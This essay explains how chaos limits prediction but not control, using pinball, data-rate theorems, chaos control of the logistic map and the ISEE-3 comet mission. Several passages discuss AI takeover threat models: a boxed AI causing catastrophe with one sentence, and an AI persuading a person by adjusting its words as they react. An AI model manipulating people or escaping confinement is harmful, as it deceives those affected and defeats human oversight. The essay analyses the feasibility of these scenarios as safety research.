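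The factor of five is a low estimate because it leaves out the gap and the difference in direction that the balls had before each bounce. With both included, the gap grows by a factor of about 6.9 per bounce even on the path where it grows most slowly, straight back and forth between two disks. The limit is then about ten bounces. As the horizon formula implies, better aim adds few bounces. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three bounces, and a millionfold improvement, down to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more bounces.

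Heninger concluded that the limit applies to any intelligence, however good its simulations and launcher are. A player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, so the chaos limits how skilled a player can be.

He and Aysja Johnson made this part of a wider argument about superintelligence, which they defined as having unlimited cognitive ability but still obeying the laws of physics. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and machines play chess much better than people do, but nobody can plan a pinball shot beyond a few bounces. The page rejects stories in which an AI locked in a box causes a catastrophe by saying one carefully chosen sentence, because some event in the chain between the two will depend on something chaotic. It applies the same reasoning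 to persuasion. Chaos in nerve cells typically amplifies small differences within a second, so a machine could not find the most persuasive sentence by testing thousands on an exact simulation of the listener.

The page makes weaker claims than some of its critics suggest. It says that humans are far from the best possible performance at many tasks and that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. It also allows that parts of the brain may not behave chaotically and that people are often predictable.

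### Correction instead of foresight

The essayist Gwern replied on the forum LessWrong that Heninger's conclusion about skill did not follow from his calculation, which describes a ball with no player. Gwern wrote that the conclusion would have been the same if the answer had been 13 bounces or 1,200, so the number was irrelevant.

In his view, a player who can act on the ball again needs a forecast that lasts only until the next action. He gave the example of a tokamak, a machine that confines very hot gas with magnetic fields. The gas is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but control systems that are not especially sophisticated hold it in place by reacting very fast. Fast reactions, good predictions and powerful interventions can therefore partly replace one another.

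Other replies pointed out, as Heninger had, that an agent can stay away from the chaos. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Heninger saw this as evidence of the ceiling, because the players have to avoid the parts of the board where they cannot plan. His critics concluded that there is no ceiling, because the disks don't limit how many ramp shots a player can make in a row. A player who makes the shot 99% of the time averages 99 successes before a miss, and one who makes it 99.9% of the time averages 999. Gwern added that someone who really needed a high score would tamper with the machine.

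I think the disagreement comes from two meanings of "pinball skill". A player cannot touch the ball while it is among the disks, so the calculation limits planning to about a dozen bounces on each trip through them. We can infer little from this limit about how long the whole game can last.

Control engineers have a theorem that relates the difficulty of predicting something to the difficulty of controlling it. One reviewer of Heninger's page went further than Heninger and was wrong to write that the two are unrelated.

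### The price of a bounce

Suppose the player can now nudge the ball with a magnet after every bounce. Let x be the ball's distance from the path the player wants. Each bounce multiplies x by 5, and the magnet then shifts x by an amount the player chooses.

The player never knows x exactly, only that it lies in some interval of width W. The bounce stretches this interval to 5W. The magnet can slide the interval along but cannot make it narrower, since it moves every possible position by the same amount. Only a new measurement can narrow it. A measurement that delivers R bits distinguishes 2^R cases, which leaves an interval of width 5W/2^R. The uncertainty stays bounded only if 2^R is at least 5, so

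R ≥ log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per bounce

This is the data-rate theorem for one unstable variable. With several variables, the required data rate is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors greater than 1. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), Tatikonda and Mitter proved a general version, and Nair and Evans proved one for systems with noise. The limit applies to sensors as well as communication links. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves that, in linear systems without noise in their motion, measurements must carry information about the unstable part at least as fast as that part expands.

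Noise slightly increases the amount of information the sensor must provide. Suppose random disturbances widen the interval by B at each bounce. If the sensor can give only five different readings, the interval grows by B at each bounce and the player eventually loses the ball. With six possible readings, or 2.58 bits, the interval's width settles at 6B.

The player also needs a strong enough magnet. If the magnet can shift the ball's arrival point by at most 1 mm, it can't correct a ball that is more than 0.25 mm off the path. That ball would be more than 1.25 mm off after the next bounce, and the magnet couldn't bring it back to within 0.25 mm. The deviation would then keep growing, however much the player knows.

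Under the theorem, the two sides' calculations are compatible. Heninger's player launches the ball once. Placing it to within an atom's width, relative to the 2 cm radius of a disk, amounts to 27.6 bits of information, and each bounce uses up at least 2.32 of them, so they run out after at most 12 bounces. Gwern's player measures the ball again after every bounce and gets new information as fast as the old information becomes useless. Keeping the ball on its path for 1,000 bounces takes at least 2,320 bits in total, but no single measurement has to be nearly as fine as an atom's width.

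So the growth factor determines both how soon a single measurement becomes useless for prediction and how fast a controller must take in new ones.

Gwern argued, less convincingly, that if a system is extremely sensitive at some points, it must be extremely insensitive at others, so a controller can concentrate on the sensitive ones. Many systems are uneven like this, including the Lorenz system. But the doubling map doubles errors at every point, so it has no insensitive region.

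The data rate a controller needs also depends on its target. According to *Invariance Properties*, the smallest data rate that can hold a nonlinear system at a steady state depends on how fast small deviations grow near that state. In the Lorenz system at its standard values, a small deviation from steady turning spirals outwards and grows as e^(0.094t) in two directions, so holding the fluid there takes about 0.27 bits per time unit. At the origin, where the fluid doesn't move, deviations grow as e^(11.8t), and holding it there takes about 17 bits per time unit, some 63 times as many. Keeping the state inside the trapping ball of radius 40 takes no data, since the state never leaves the ball.

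### Holding the logistic map still

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to control a chaotic system with very small interventions. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many repeating orbits, all unstable, so a trajectory occasionally passes near each of them and then leaves. Their method is to choose the orbit that gives the best performance, wait until the system comes close to it, and then make small changes to a parameter to keep the system there.

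The logistic map x → rx(1 − x) at r = 3.8 is simple enough to do by hand. The simplest repeating orbit is a fixed point, a value that the map sends to itself:

x* = 1 − 1/r = 0.7368

The slope of the map at this point is 2 − r, or −1.8. If x is a small distance e above the fixed point, it will be 1.8e below it after one step, then 3.24e above it, and so on until it is far away.

The controller can change r slightly at each step. Near the fixed point, x(1 − x) is 0.1939, so raising r by Δr raises the next value of x by 0.1939·Δr. To cancel the deviation, this must equal 1.8e, which gives

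Δr = 9.28e

If r may change by at most 0.05, or 1.3%, the rule can cancel deviations of up to 0.05/9.28, or 0.0054. The controller therefore starts adjusting r only when x happens to fall between 0.7315 and 0.7422.

For example, suppose x reaches 0.7400, which is 0.0032 too high. The controller raises r by 0.029 for one step, which makes the next value 0.7368 instead of 0.7311. That is only 0.00008 below the fixed point. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the map, which the rule leaves out. One more correction cuts the error to about 0.00000006, and the corrections after that are tiny.

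The controller has to wait until the orbit enters the window. If the orbit visited every part of its trapping region equally often, this would happen about once in 71 steps, though the true frequencies at r = 3.8 are uneven. Halving the largest allowed change in r halves the window and roughly doubles the wait. Ott and colleagues found that the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, like escape times in transient chaos. In their main example, the Hénon map, the orbit must be close to the target in two directions, and the average wait grows slightly faster as the allowed change shrinks. Their formula implies that a tenfold cut makes the wait about 15 times as long.

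The method doesn't require the system's equations, because an experimenter can estimate the fixed point, the slope and the effect of the parameter from past measurements. In the same year, experimenters used it on a physical system without a model. They held the system on a steady orbit or on one that repeated every second cycle, and switched between the two at will.

Noise can make control fail. Suppose each step adds a normally distributed random error to x. The rule cancels the whole deviation at each step, so errors do not build up, and control fails only when a single error exceeds 0.0054. This happens about once in 14 million steps if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.001, and about once in 140 if it is 0.002. After a failure, the orbit wanders chaotically until it next falls into the window. Doubling the noise therefore reduces the share of time that the controller holds the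 orbit from nearly all to about two thirds.

*Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization*, by Khovanov, Khovanova and McClintock, studies these failures in the same map, also at r = 3.8. It compares the rule with a gentler one that turns a deviation e into −0.8e instead of cancelling it. Under the gentler rule, failures typically build up over several steps as errors happen to push in a consistent pattern, which gives a warning. Watching for this pattern and adding one push in the opposite direction substantially increased the average time between failures. Under the original rule, there is no such pattern to watch for because one bad step is enough to cause a failure.

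### Reacting too late

So far the controller has acted on the current value of x. Real controllers take time to measure, to calculate and to act. Claussen and Schuster (2004), in *Improved control of delayed measured systems*, show that if the measurement is τ steps old, a controller that corrects in proportion to it can succeed only if deviations grow per step by a factor of less than

1 + 1/τ

The limit is 2 for a delay of one step and 1.5 for a delay of two. Deviations from the fixed point of the logistic map grow 1.8-fold per step, which is between these limits. A controller one step late can barely hold the map there, since deviations shrink by only about 10% per step even at the best setting, and a controller two steps late can't hold it at all. In Heninger's game, where the gap grows at least fivefold per bounce, this kind of controller fails even with a delay of one bounce.

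A controller can also work without the fixed point's location by reacting to the change between successive measurements. *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems* gives the limit for this method as 1 + 1/(τ + ½), where τ is the delay in steps. For a delay of one step the limit is 1.67, which is too low for the logistic map at r = 3.8.

Claussen and Schuster's remedy is to have the controller remember the corrections it has made since the last measurement and use them to work out where the system is now. This removes the limit on the growth factor, but it shrinks the starting window, because the system must start close enough to the target to still be within reach when the first correction takes effect. With a delay of two steps, the window for the logistic map shrinks by a factor of 1.8², from 0.0054 to about 0.0017 on either side of the target. With a growth factor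 of 5, it would shrink 25-fold.

The same calculation applies roughly to weather control, though nobody has reliably steered even a single hurricane. AI Impacts notes that people can already influence the weather a little, for example by seeding clouds, but that steering it would mean adjusting the intervention daily as uncertainty grows. In GraphCast, errors in the large-scale pattern double about once a day, so a controller using week-old measurements would face errors about 128 times as large as one with fresh data. Errors in the atmosphere also grow in a great many directions, and each direction adds to the information the controller needs.

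### Small pushes towards distant targets

Chaos amplifies deliberate changes as well as errors, so a controller that knows the system well enough can use a tiny push to steer it to a distant state. Researchers call this targeting.

The doubling map shows how small the push can be. To make x equal 0.3 after 20 steps, the controller keeps the first 20 binary digits of the starting value and replaces the rest with the binary digits of 0.3. This moves the start by less than a millionth. Each step of the map deletes the first digit, so after 20 steps x is exactly 0.3. The same method reaches any other target, also with a push of less than a millionth.

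The push is small, but to land within 0.001 of the target, the controller must set the starting value to within about a billionth. If it can adjust x again after ten steps, a millionth is precise enough. A single push can therefore steer x only as far ahead as x can be forecast, and correcting along the way extends that horizon.

Targeting also shortens the wait in Ott and colleagues' method. Changing r once by up to 0.05 can move the next value of the logistic map by about 0.01 in either direction. At r = 3.8, differences grow about 1.5-fold per step on average, so within about ten steps the values the controller could reach spread over most of the trapping region. The controller can therefore choose a change that brings the orbit into the window around the fixed point in about ten steps instead of seventy.

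Space agencies have used the same principle. In 1978 NASA launched ISEE-3, a satellite for studying the solar wind, and put it in orbit around a point between the Earth and the Sun, about 1.5 million km from Earth, where the gravity of the two bodies lets a satellite circle the Sun in step with the Earth. Orbits around this point are unstable, and a small deviation grows by a factor of e in about 23 days. The satellite therefore needed occasional small corrections to stay there, and the ground crew had weeks to make them.

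In 1982 the crew used the instability to leave, starting the satellite back towards the Earth with a small engine burn. Over the next year and a half they guided it past the Moon five times. Each pass worked like a bounce off one of Heninger's disks, since a small difference in how close the satellite came made a larger difference in the direction it left. The last pass, about 120 km above the surface in December 1983, sent it out of the Earth–Moon system. In September 1985, using fuel left from its original mission, it flew through the tail of comet Giacobini-Zinner and became the first spacecraft to visit a comet. The crew kept measuring and correcting its path between passes, and if they had stopped tracking it after the 1982 burn, it would almost certainly have missed the comet.

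### Forecasting a system with a controller in it

A forecast based on the uncontrolled attractor can be badly wrong once a controller acts on the system. Someone who watched the uncontrolled logistic map at r = 3.8 for a million steps would expect x to spend very roughly 1.4% of its time within 0.0054 of the fixed point. Once a controller has brought x into that range, x stays there if there is little noise. The forecast that x will stay between about 0.18 and 0.95 is still right, but it leaves out nearly everything of interest.

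*Controlling a Chaotic System* (Singer, Wang and Bau, 1991) describes an experiment that used low-energy feedback to turn chaotic flow into smooth flow in a real fluid, which heat drove around a closed loop. In the Lorenz system, a controller that held the fluid in steady turning would also make the exact forecast that x is below zero half the time false, because x would keep the same sign.

The statistical stability of Lorenz-type systems does not rule out this kind of control, because it holds only for changes that barely alter the slopes of the rule. In the logistic map, the controller changes the next value of x by less than 0.01, but it changes the slope at the fixed point from −1.8 to 0, which turns an unstable point into an attractor. A small constant change to r could not do this.

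From the equations alone, a forecaster can only list the orbits that a controller could choose with small interventions. At r = 3.8, the same knob could hold x at 0.737 or make it alternate between 0.374 and 0.889. Ott and colleagues saw this choice as an advantage of chaotic systems, since small changes to a system with a stable cycle only shift the cycle slightly. (They speculated that the brain might need chaos for the same reason, but offered no evidence.) To predict which orbit the system will end up on, the forecaster also has to know the controller's goal.

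The forecaster also has to know whether the measurement error, multiplied by its growth during the controller's reaction time, stays small enough for the controller to correct. By that test, a plan that depends on one sentence spoken today and a chain of events over ten years is hopeless, as AI Impacts argues. The argument is weaker against an AI that stays in the conversation. It doesn't need an exact copy of the listener's brain, because it can see how the person reacts and adjust its next sentence, as human salespeople do.

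Someone in the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's work observed that this kind of influence would also end when contact did, and that other agents with faster feedback could undo it. In the logistic map, a rival who can shift x by more than 0.0054 every few steps will keep x away from the fixed point, however well the controller calculates its corrections.
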